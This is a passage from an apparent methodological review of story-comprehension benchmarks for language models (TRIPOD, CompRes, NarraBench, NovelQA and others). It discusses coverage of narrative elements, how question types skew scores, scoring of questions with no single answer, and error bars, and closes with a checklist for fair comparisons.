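The columns add up to more than 22 because MCTest has two ticks and NarrativeQA and FriendsQA have three each. Every other entry has one. Sang's team point out that even in the benchmarks with more than one tick, different items usually test different elements, so few items require a reader to combine, for example, what a character wants with where she is.

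Ten of the 11 entries in the first four rows test events, and none tests functional structure. All three tests of functional structure are in the "other" row, which consists mostly of labelling tasks, such as marking the words that denote events or working out which names and pronouns refer to the same character. Functional structure could also be tested with multiple-choice questions, such as "Which event turns the locked barn into a problem?"

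### Changing the doubtful ticks

The table seems to list the wrong format for two benchmarks. It has TellMeWhy as multiple choice, although its answers are free text, and TORQUE as relation detection, although its readers answer written questions about a passage. If TORQUE were counted among the usual formats, 11 of the 12 entries in that group would test events, which hardly changes the result.

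The ticks for events matter more. TellMeWhy asks why characters do things, and Sang's team count goals as part of character. LAMBADA's missing words are mostly names and common nouns, and the Children's Book Test has a category of questions in which the missing word is a name. If all three benchmarks got a tick for character and LAMBADA lost its tick for events, the totals would be 12 for events and 11 for characters, instead of 13 and 8. The apparent neglect of characters therefore depends on a few debatable decisions.

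The shortage of tests of functional structure is harder to dismiss. Sang's team put *Screenplay Summarization Using Latent Narrative Structure* (2020) under functional structure in their grid of elements and scopes, but left it out of the table. Adding it would give the summary row its first tick in that column. However, the paper presents a summarising method that uses knowledge of turning points in films, and a good summary doesn't have to identify them. The survey also mentions a collection of spoken stories with clauses labelled by type, which is also missing from the table. Even with both added, functional structure would have only 5 entries out of 24.

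A tick also doesn't show how many items cover an element. FairytaleQA, which the survey cites but the table omits, would get a tick for setting because 6 percent of its questions are about it. NarrativeQA's tick for setting represents roughly 4,700 questions, if about 10 percent of its questions ask for a location, as in the sample that Kočiský's team examined. TRIPOD's tick for functional structure represents 495 turning points, only 75 of them in the test set.

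### Turning points in films: TRIPOD

TRIPOD, the dataset from *Movie Plot Analysis via Turning Point Identification* (Papalampidi, Keller and Lapata, 2019), uses five turning points from screenwriting theory. Annotators read Wikipedia plot synopses of 99 films, about 35 sentences each, and chose one sentence for each turning point. The last column gives the average distance between two annotators' choices, as a share of the synopsis's length.

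| Turning point | Definition | Expected position | Distance between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | First important event after the introduction of setting and characters | 10% | 3.3% |
| Change of plans | Event that defines the main goal | 25% | 5.0% |
| Point of no return | Event that commits the main characters fully to the goal | 50% | 10.6% |
| Major setback | Event where everything falls apart, at least for a while | 75% | 1.1% |
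| Climax | Final event of the main story and its resolution | 94.5% | 1.5% |

The scheme assumes that every story has all five. In the goat story, the rising river gives Ilse her goal, and breaking the window commits her to it. The goats get out in the same sentence, with no setback in between, but an annotator would still have to choose a sentence for the major setback.

The two annotators picked the same sentence for 16 of the 25 turning points (64 percent), but these came from only five films. They disagreed most about the point of no return, which is understandable, since people often commit to something gradually.

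Films follow conventions, so position alone is a strong clue to which sentence in a synopsis describes a turning point. In the 15 test films, choosing the sentence at the most typical position for each turning point was right 28 percent of the time. The best program of 2019 was right 41 percent of the time, or on ten more of the 75 turning points. On average, though, both methods missed the right sentence by the same distance, 7.3 percent of the synopsis.

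A program might also find some of TRIPOD's turning points by looking for an emotional sentence in roughly the right place. *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (2020) tested whether measures of surprise and suspense could locate these turning points, and versions that took sentiment into account did well.

The task is much harder in the full screenplays, which average more than 130 scenes. Papalampidi and colleagues told annotators which synopsis sentences were the turning points and asked them to find the matching scenes. Two annotators chose at least one scene in common for 57 percent of the turning points. A program that first had to find the turning points in the synopsis overlapped with the annotators' choices 9 percent of the time. Guessing from the expected positions did slightly better, at 11 percent.

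Evaluations of current models on TRIPOD should report the score from guessing by position alongside the model's. Films that break the conventions with an early setback or a late change of plans would be the most informative additions.

### Problems and solutions in the news: CompRes

Levi, Mor and colleagues (2020), in *CompRes*, labelled 1,099 sentences from 29 news articles. They used three labels, and a sentence could have any combination of them or none:

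- **Complication:** an event that points to a problem or tension.
- **Resolution:** a release of the tension, or a way of coping with it. Partial, temporary and hypothetical solutions count.
- **Success:** an achievement or a good state of affairs.

A warning that a product can cause bleeding from the eyes and ears counts as a complication, while a sentence about Amsterdam's pride in its canals and art scene counts as a success.

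These labels seem to capture what a sentence reports more than its role in the story. Bleeding from the eyes is a problem wherever it appears in an article, and Amsterdam's canals don't have to be the outcome of anything. The event in "Her brother Jon borrowed the coat and left for the ferry" causes all of Ilse's trouble, but nobody would recognise it as a complication without reading on.

RoBERTa, trained on the labelled sentences, reached an F1 of 0.90 for complications, 0.64 for resolutions and 0.56 for successes. The test set was only three articles. The score for complications is also less impressive because 52 percent of the sentences in the dataset are complications. A program that labelled every sentence a complication would have perfect recall and a precision of about 0.52, for an F1 of 0.68, which is higher than the 0.61 of the team's simpler program, which only counted words.

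The annotators could accept or change labels suggested by a model, which may have increased their agreement. Agreement was high for complications (kappa 0.82) and lower for resolutions (0.64).

A larger version followed, with 2,209 sentences from 46 articles. *Detecting Narrative Elements in Informational Text* (Levi, Mor and colleagues, 2022) reports an average F1 of up to 0.77. The share of sentences labelled as complications varies greatly by subject, from 47 of the 200 about travel to 25 of the 28 about crime. A model could exploit this by treating crime words as signs of a complication. But the team's tests across different subjects gave robust results, which suggests that topic isn't the main clue.

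### Personal accounts: Ouyang and McKeown

The third test of functional structure uses stories that people told about their own lives. *Towards Automatic Detection of Narrative Structure* (Ouyang and McKeown, 2014) uses the linguist William Labov's theory, which divides such stories into six elements. The abstract gives the story's subject, and the orientation gives the time, place and people. The complicating action moves the story forward. The evaluation establishes the story's point, the resolution gives the final outcome, and the coda brings the listener back to the present.

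Their program looked only for complicating actions, using clues such as clause length and the tense of the main verb, and reached an F-score of 71.55 percent. According to Levi and colleagues, the data came from 20 spoken narratives that Labov collected. Complicating actions are the most common of the six elements, so here too a program could score fairly well by applying the label freely.

"Complicating action" and "complication" mean different things. Labov's complicating action includes any step that moves the story along, so Jon's departure for the ferry would count. It would not count as a complication under the CompRes rules, because leaving for a ferry isn't in itself a problem. The 2022 table has the same tick for both datasets and for TRIPOD, although a model could do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

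### NarraBench: fifty aspects and a code

Hamilton and colleagues used a much longer list for NarraBench, with fifty aspects grouped into twelve features under four dimensions. The dimensions are story (what happens and to whom), narration (who speaks, from what perspective and in what style), discourse (the order and pace in which the reader learns things) and situatedness (the real-world context, such as the author and genre).

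Each aspect has a three-part code for the kind of judgement it requires:

- **Scale:** local or global.
- **Mode:** discrete (a single value), progressive (a series of values over the course of the story) or holistic (an answer in ordinary prose).
- **Variance:** deterministic (one right answer), perspectival (many acceptable ones) or, in between, consensus (answers cluster around a clear favourite).

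"Who speaks?" is local, discrete and deterministic. "What is the moral of the story?" is global, holistic and perspectival. (The middle scale for features such as suspense appears in the text of NarraBench, but the tables code these features as global.)

The team found 78 candidate benchmarks from the past twelve years. They gave each usable benchmark the same kind of code as the aspect it tests, then measured the distance between the two codes by counting the parts that differed. A benchmark with one correct moral per story differs from the ideal only in variance, so its distance is 1.

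| Distance | Rating | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good | 10 |
| 1 | Decent | 14 |
| 2 | Poor | 10 |
| 3 | Bad, ignored | 5 |
| Not rated | No available data | 39 |

From this, Hamilton's team estimate that existing benchmarks cover about 27 percent of the list. They give no formula, but a simple one reproduces the figure. Take the closest benchmark for each aspect, with distance d, and give the aspect a credit of 1 − d/3. An aspect with no benchmark gets nothing. Seven aspects have a benchmark at distance 0, seven at distance 1 and five at distance 2:

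coverage = (7 × 1 + 7 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3) / 50 = 13.3/50 = 27%

The same calculation for each dimension shows where the gaps are.

| Dimension | Aspects | Exact match | Partial match | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 28 | 4 | 8 | 31% |
| Narration | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4% |
| Discourse | 8 | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| Situatedness | 6 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

No listed benchmark tests any of the five aspects of style, which include figurative language and allusions to other texts. The only tests of perspective cover dialogue, and the only test of revelation covers suspense, all at distance 2. No listed benchmark tests whether a model can tell through whose eyes the reader sees a scene. If the goat story followed Jon to the ferry and back, the discovery of the key would surprise the reader too, and no listed benchmark has a question about that kind of surprise.

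Some of NarraBench's counts conflict. The 2025 text implies seven exact matches, but the tables contain ten. The team ran seven on three small open models, which may explain the error. The text also counts 19 benchmarks for the story dimension, but the detailed list has 22. The version that Hamilton and colleagues published in March 2026 keeps the two main figures, 78 benchmarks and 27 percent.

### What the 27 percent depends on

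Coverage depends most on how strict the matching is. It would be 14 percent if only exact matches counted, and 38 percent if any benchmark up to distance 2 counted in full. How the list divides the features has little effect. Style can be counted as missing five times and plot structure only once, but giving all twelve features equal weight would raise the total only to 28 percent.

A more serious problem is that the code records the form of an answer but not the subject of the benchmark. Two of the ten exact matches are REASONS, which tests attribution in scientific literature, and TimeAware, which tests the recall of facts across time. Neither tests story reading, but they match because "Who is the author?" and "What is the date?" have short, definite answers. Genre is covered by a benchmark on guessing genre from book covers, setting by one on working out where a photograph was taken,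 and suspense by one on conflicting knowledge. If author, date, genre, setting and suspense are not counted as covered, coverage falls to 20 percent.

Other choices push the estimate down. To count, a benchmark needed public data and code that would run on any language model. That makes sense for assembling a working test suite, which was the aim of Hamilton's team. But half of the 78 candidates were excluded for lack of data, so an aspect can look neglected even though a test for it exists. Some makers had withheld their data because the texts were in copyright, as recent novels are, so the rule tends to exclude the tests that are hardest to pass from memory. NoCha, whose claims about new novels are mostly unpublished, isn't among the 34 benchmarks that the team matched to an aspect.

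Events show most clearly how much these choices matter. They are the best-covered element in the 2022 table, with 13 of 22 entries, but have no benchmark in NarraBench. The two lists share no datasets. Hamilton's team knew of many collections with labelled events, but none met their requirement that a benchmark be ready to run. Sang's team had no such requirement. Researchers have therefore studied events in stories at length, but someone who wants to test a new model on them may still have to write the code.

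An audit could have one column for whether a test exists, another for whether anybody can run it, and a third for the number of items, which a tick doesn't show. Hamilton and colleagues call their list a scaffolding for others to refine, and they concede that nobody has measured how much each aspect matters to understanding a story. They also note that treating aspects as separate parts plays down how much they depend on one another. Jon's silence, for example, is an event, a clue to his character and a way of keeping the reader guessing.

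In their trial run, GPT-OSS 20B, one of the small open models, scored 100 percent on the test of emotions and 0 percent on the test of character attributes. These scores suggest that something went wrong with the format of the answers, and that a benchmark can cover an aspect of a story without measuring it well.

### Plot holes, morals and narrative function

Several newer benchmarks deal with parts of a story that have no column in the 2022 table, or an almost empty one.

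FlawedFictions, which Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov released in 2025, tests whether a model can detect plot holes. One way to make such an item is to change a sentence so that it contradicts another. The goat story could end with Ilse taking the barn key out of her own pocket, where it had been all day. Every sentence would still make sense alone, but a reader who remembered the broken window would wonder why she hadn't used the key. Items like this are rare in having both global scope and a definite answer. However, a model that had memorized the original story might spot the change more easily.

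Hamilton and colleagues match FlawedFictions to the aspect "plot" at distance 1, because they consider a story's plot open to interpretation, whereas the benchmark has one right answer. Here the distance seems to be a strength of the benchmark, since two readers may summarise the goat story differently but both should notice that the key can't have been in two places.

MORABLES (Marcuzzo and colleagues, 2025) uses fables to test moral reasoning. It is also at distance 1 for the same reason, and the objection is stronger here. Fables often come with a stated moral, which the test maker can use as a reference answer, but the goat story has none. One reader might conclude that people should check the pockets of a borrowed coat, and another that repairing the damage is worth more than an apology. If a multiple-choice item offered both, it would be unfair to mark either one wrong.

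In *LitVISTA*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test what they call narrative orchestration, which concerns the role of a passage in the whole. Their benchmark covers narrative function in literary texts, whereas TRIPOD, CompRes and the personal accounts use other kinds of sources.

In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a whole story and decides which of two others is more similar to it. Suppose it reads the goat story. In one alternative, a man's dog is shut in a car on the beach as the tide comes in, because his sister has walked off with the keys. In the other, Ilse locks her goats in the barn and sells them the next day. Either could be called more similar, since the first alternative shares the goat story's plot and the second shares its goats. The team therefore had to define similarity before asking anyone to judge it, and they aimed for a definition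 that fits both narrative theory and readers' intuitions.

### Questions with no single right answer

NarraBench classes 20 of its 50 aspects as having one correct answer, 11 as having several possible answers with one clear favourite, and 19 as perspectival, meaning that the answer depends on the reader. It reports that all except two of the existing benchmarks it examined have a single correct answer for each item. Its detailed list seems to contain four exceptions, which is still very few. Questions about motives, morals and suspense are therefore either missing or forced into a format that allows only one correct answer, even though readers may disagree.

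There are several ways to score such questions. Suppose 20 people read the goat story and say why Jon mended the window. Twelve say he felt guilty, five say he wanted to avoid a quarrel, and three say he was being kind.

The simplest method accepts only the most common answer. This suits consensus questions, but here it would mark eight of the 20 readers wrong. A second method accepts any answer a reader gave unless the story contradicts it. This is fair to unusual readings, but a model could earn full marks with vague answers that fit almost any story.

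The third method compares distributions. The test maker asks the model the same question many times and adds up the overlap between its answers and the readers':

overlap = Σ min(share of readers, share of model's answers)

A model that always answers "guilt" has an overlap of 0.60. One that answers "guilt" 50 percent of the time, "quarrel" 30 percent and "kindness" 20 percent has an overlap of 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90.

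That seems a strange thing to reward in a reading test. Someone who has thought about the story and settled on guilt has understood it at least as well as someone who changes his mind every time he is asked. Comparing distributions makes more sense when the question is about readers themselves, such as how many of them would feel suspense when the river rises. The comparison also needs many readers, because with 20, the 60 percent for guilt has a margin of error of about 21 points.

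The second method is probably the best of the three for testing comprehension, as long as answers must cite evidence from the story. A test maker can also ask what the story rules out. Readers may never agree on why Jon mended the window, but they should all reject the suggestion that he broke it himself.

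## Comparing scores across story elements

Makers of benchmarks that cover several story elements usually still publish one overall score. It is an average of the scores on each type of question, weighted by the number of items:

overall = Σ (type's share of items × score on that type)

Suppose that 95 percent of a benchmark's items are about events and 5 percent about setting.

| | Events | Setting | Overall | Types counted equally |
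|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 88% | 70% |
| Model B | 86% | 80% | 86% | 83% |

Model A's overall score is almost the same as its score on events, although it misses half of the questions about setting. Even a perfect score on setting would raise its overall score by only 2.5 points. Weighting the two question types equally puts model B well ahead.

The right average depends on the purpose. The weighted average predicts how a model would do on more questions in the same mix, but that mix may just reflect what the question writers found easy to ask, as it partly does in FairytaleQA. Equal weights remove this effect but give a lot of influence to types with very few questions. Publishing the score and the number of items for every type is safest, because readers can then apply their own weights.

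### NovelQA: questions sorted in two ways

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,305 questions about 89 English novels averaging more than 200,000 tokens. The question writers, mostly students of English literature, chose novels they had already read and recorded the evidence for each answer. They wrote about half of the questions from templates, such as how many times a character does something. The team designed these templates after tests showed that models struggled with information spread over several chapters and with details that don't affect the main theme. The mix of questions therefore partly reflects what was hard for models at the time.

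Each question has a free-answer version and a multiple-choice version. GPT-4 graded the free answers and wrote the wrong options for the multiple-choice version. Readers who knew the books scored 90 percent on free answers and 97 percent on multiple choice, but these scores cover only 100 questions about five novels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the models in the paper, scoring 62.3 percent on free answers and 77.9 percent on multiple choice.

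One classification is by what the question asks about. The table gives GPT-4's scores from 2024 in both formats, and free-answer scores that Ou and Lapata published in June 2026 for Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open-weight model. (The paper's multiple-choice breakdown has GPT-4's name above another model's scores, but the averages show which scores are GPT-4's.)

| Type | Example | Questions | GPT-4, free answer | GPT-4, multiple choice | Qwen3-30B, free answer |
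|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | What does Clarissa repair before the party? | 591 | 66% | 90% | 67% |
| Times | How many times has Kitty kissed Walter? | 463 | 21% | 46% | 22% |
| Character | Who is Miss Beirne? | 422 | 62% | 81% | 62% |
| Meaning | Which chapter has a sentence that means this? | 366 | 32% | 55% | 54% |
| Setting | Where did Diana's cousins leave for the concert? | 264 | 57% | 86% | 67% |
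| Relation | Who belongs to the ABC friends? | 165 | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Span | In which years do the first and last events happen? | 34 | 18% | 53% | 10% |
| All | | 2,305 | 47% | 72% | 51% |

The two sets of free-answer scores aren't strictly comparable because Ou and Lapata used 2,177 of the questions, a different model judge and a system that retrieves scenes instead of supplying the whole novel. Their results are also a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

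The other classification is by complexity. A "multi-hop" question needs evidence from several paragraphs or chapters, so it roughly corresponds to global scope. A "single-hop" question needs only one sentence or a few adjacent ones. A "detail" question also needs only local evidence but concerns something too minor to affect the plot, such as how many candles a servant lights in *Les Misérables*.

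### Counting kisses

A fifth of the questions in NovelQA are counting questions, which the benchmark labels "times". One sample question on the NovelQA website asks how many times Robert has written to his sister and offers 11, 9, 12 and 10 as options. A reader could understand everything Robert writes and still get this wrong, because telling 10 letters from 11 requires keeping a tally. Another question asks how many times the phrase "take away another man" appears in a novel, which a word processor's search function could answer without any understanding of the text.

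Some counts also depend on what the question writer considered one occurrence. If the question were how many times somebody handles the key in the goat story, the answer could be two (Ilse puts it in her coat and Jon finds it) or three if turning it in the lock counts separately.

These 463 questions distort the results for complexity because they are all multi-hop and make up 57 percent of the multi-hop category. The 206 questions about meaning have a similar effect on the "detail" category. GPT-4's multiple-choice scores are very different when recalculated without these two groups.

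| Complexity | All questions | Group left out | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 89% | None | 89% |
| Multi-hop | 60% | Times | 80% |
| Detail | 58% | Meaning | 76% |

About two thirds of the gap between single-hop and multi-hop questions disappears. The 60 percent mostly reflects GPT-4's trouble with counting, so it is weak evidence that the model couldn't connect distant parts of a novel.

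Questions labeled "meaning" ask a model either to explain a symbol or passage or to find the chapter that contains a paraphrased sentence. GPT-4 correctly answered 88 percent of the single-hop and multi-hop questions about meaning but only 30 percent of the detail ones, where guessing among four options would score 25 percent. Most of the detail questions probably ask for the chapter. Wang and colleagues suggest that low scores on meaning partly reflect difficulty with abstract concepts, but GPT-4's scores suggest that the difficulty is in finding the sentence.

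"Relation" also mixes kinds of questions. Some ask how a character is related to an alias of the same character. GPT-4 answered that Miss Maria Ward and Lady Bertram in *Mansfield Park* were sisters, but Miss Ward became Lady Bertram when she married. That mistake has more to do with identifying characters than with understanding how two people get along.

Counting questions can change which model is ahead. On free answers, GPT-4 led Claude 2.1 by 46.9 to 46.0 percent. Without the counting questions, and with each other type weighted by its number of questions, Claude 2.1 would lead by about 55 to 54 percent. Both leads are too small to matter, but a ranking based on the overall score would show only GPT-4's.

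An overall score can also hide where a new method helps. Ou and Lapata's system scored 5.7 points higher overall than Tree of Agents with the same size of model. It scored 9 to 10 points higher on plot, character, setting and meaning, but about a point lower on counting. They explain that some multi-hop questions require exhaustive coverage of the book. For example, a system that looks up the most promising scenes can easily find one kiss, but it has no way to check that it has found them all.

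### Other reasons for a gap

Even with clear labels, two types of question may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the story element.

Scores also depend on answer length, because a place name is easier to get completely right than a list or an explanation. If a model gets any single fact right 90 percent of the time, it will get only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of answers right when each requires five independent facts. NovelQA's "span" questions include lists of every city or country in a story. Its instructions told models to answer in one or several words, but one template for "meaning" questions asks for a one-sentence explanation.

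GPT-4 answered 83 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the evidence came in the first 100,000 tokens of a novel, and 59 percent when it came later. Novelists tend to introduce characters early and resolve plots late, so a test of resolutions would probably look harder than a test of characters because of position alone.

Part of the drop occurs because GPT-4 could take in only 128,000 tokens, so the team cut off the ends of longer novels. About 18 percent of the recorded evidence lies beyond 130,000 tokens. The paper lists GPT-4's answer that Percy Grimm doesn't appear in *Light in August* as an oversight, but Grimm enters only near the end, so the answer may have been true of the text GPT-4 received. These cuts affect counting most, because losing one occurrence makes the count wrong.

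Models did somewhat worse on multi-hop questions when the pieces of evidence were further apart (Spearman correlations of −0.18 to −0.25 for four models). These correlations are weak and may partly reflect the difficulty of counting, since a repeated action can occur throughout a book.

**Task format.** GPT-4 scored higher on questions about character than on those about setting in free answers (62 percent compared with 57) but lower in multiple choice (81 compared with 86). Claude 2.1's scores showed the same reversal. Within each format, GPT-4's difference is smaller than its margin of error, so neither difference is enough to conclude that one element is harder. The chance of guessing correctly can also vary by question type, because some of NovelQA's yes-or-no questions have only two options.

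**Familiarity.** Without the novels, GPT-4 scored 60.9 percent on multiple-choice questions and 34.3 percent on free-answer questions. By the closed-book formula, the text helped it on only 28 percent of the multiple-choice questions it couldn't answer without it, and on 19 percent of the free-answer ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SagaScale's filtered questions, the figure was 77 percent.

Models tend to remember a novel's plot better than its details, so memory may contribute more to GPT-4's 90 percent on plot questions than to its 46 percent on counting questions. Closed-book scores for each question type would show whether it does, but Wang and colleagues don't report them.

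### How large a gap could be chance

A score on a small set of questions would change if the test maker had happened to write different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those the test maker could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

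FairytaleQA has 1,007 test questions. If they follow the dataset's overall mix, about 46 ask for a prediction and 318 are about actions. At 80 percent accuracy, the margins are:

prediction: 1.96 × √(0.16/46) = 0.116, or about 12 points

action: 1.96 × √(0.16/318) = 0.044, or about 4 points

The test set has 65 prediction questions, which gives their score a margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing that margin to 4 points would take about 384 prediction questions. If they remained 4.6 percent of the test, the whole test would need more than 8,000 questions, so setting a quota for each question type would require far fewer.

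The margin of error for the difference between two types is √(11.6² + 4.4²), or about 12 points, so a model that scored 80 percent on actions and 70 percent on predictions might be equally good at both. Seven types make 21 pairs, and at the 95 percent level about one pair would appear to differ by chance even if the model were equally good at all seven types.

The formula works badly for small groups of questions. If a model got all 46 predictions right, the margin would be zero, even though the model could get some of another 46 wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests were worse. They recommend treating each sub-task separately and using either Bayesian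 intervals or the Wilson interval. For 46 correct answers out of 46, the Wilson interval runs from 92 to 100 percent.

Questions about the same story also aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the story may get several of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10 percent on another test, RACE-H. If every story has m questions and any two of them have the same correlation ρ, the margin grows by a factor of:

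√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

This follows from the equal-correlation case in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). FairytaleQA's test questions come from only 23 stories, so each story would have about 14 action questions but only two prediction questions. With a correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same story, the margin for actions would grow from 4.4 to 6.6 points, while the margin for predictions would grow only from 11.6 to 12.1. Adding stories would therefore help more than writing more questions about the same 23.

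Comparing two models on one question type is easier because both answer the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question. Suppose two models each score about 80 percent on the 46 predictions. The margin for the difference is 16 points if their results are treated as unrelated, but subtracting question by question reduces it to about 12 if their scores have a correlation of 0.5.

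Ou and Lapata made this kind of comparison for their overall scores. With the smaller model, a gain of 2.7 points on NovelQA was statistically reliable, but a gain of 3.2 points on DetectiveQA, which has about a quarter as many questions, was not. However, they resampled individual questions instead of whole novels, so their intervals may be too narrow.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

Suppose a model can answer where Ilse locked the goats but not why Jon kept quiet about the key. This doesn't show that the model understands setting better than character, because the two questions also differ in scope and in how many answers are acceptable. Comparing "Where did Ilse put the key?" with "Who borrowed the coat?" would be fairer, since both have short answers found in a single sentence of the story.

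To compare story elements on a larger scale, a test maker should:

1. **Use the same stories.** Write questions on every element for each story, and calculate the difference within each story before averaging. A difficult story then lowers both scores.
2. **Use the same format.** Keep the number of options, the length of the answers and the grading rules the same. If yes-or-no questions are unavoidable, correct for guessing separately.
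3. **Match the scope.** Compare local questions with local ones and global with global. Check that the evidence comes at similar points in the stories and that every model receives all of it.
4. **Check the labels.** Have two people label each question by what its answer must contain. Report counting and sentence-finding separately from story elements.
5. **Run the questions closed-book.** Report these results by type too.
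6. **Get human scores by type.** If a model scores 60 percent on character and 85 percent on setting while people score 65 and 98, the model is further behind people on setting. NovelQA's 100 human-answered questions are far too few for this, since a sample with the benchmark's usual mix would include only about seven on relations and one or two on span.
7. **Set a quota for each type.** About 250 questions give a margin of 5 points at 80 percent accuracy, before allowing for shared stories. Publish the number of questions and the interval beside every score.
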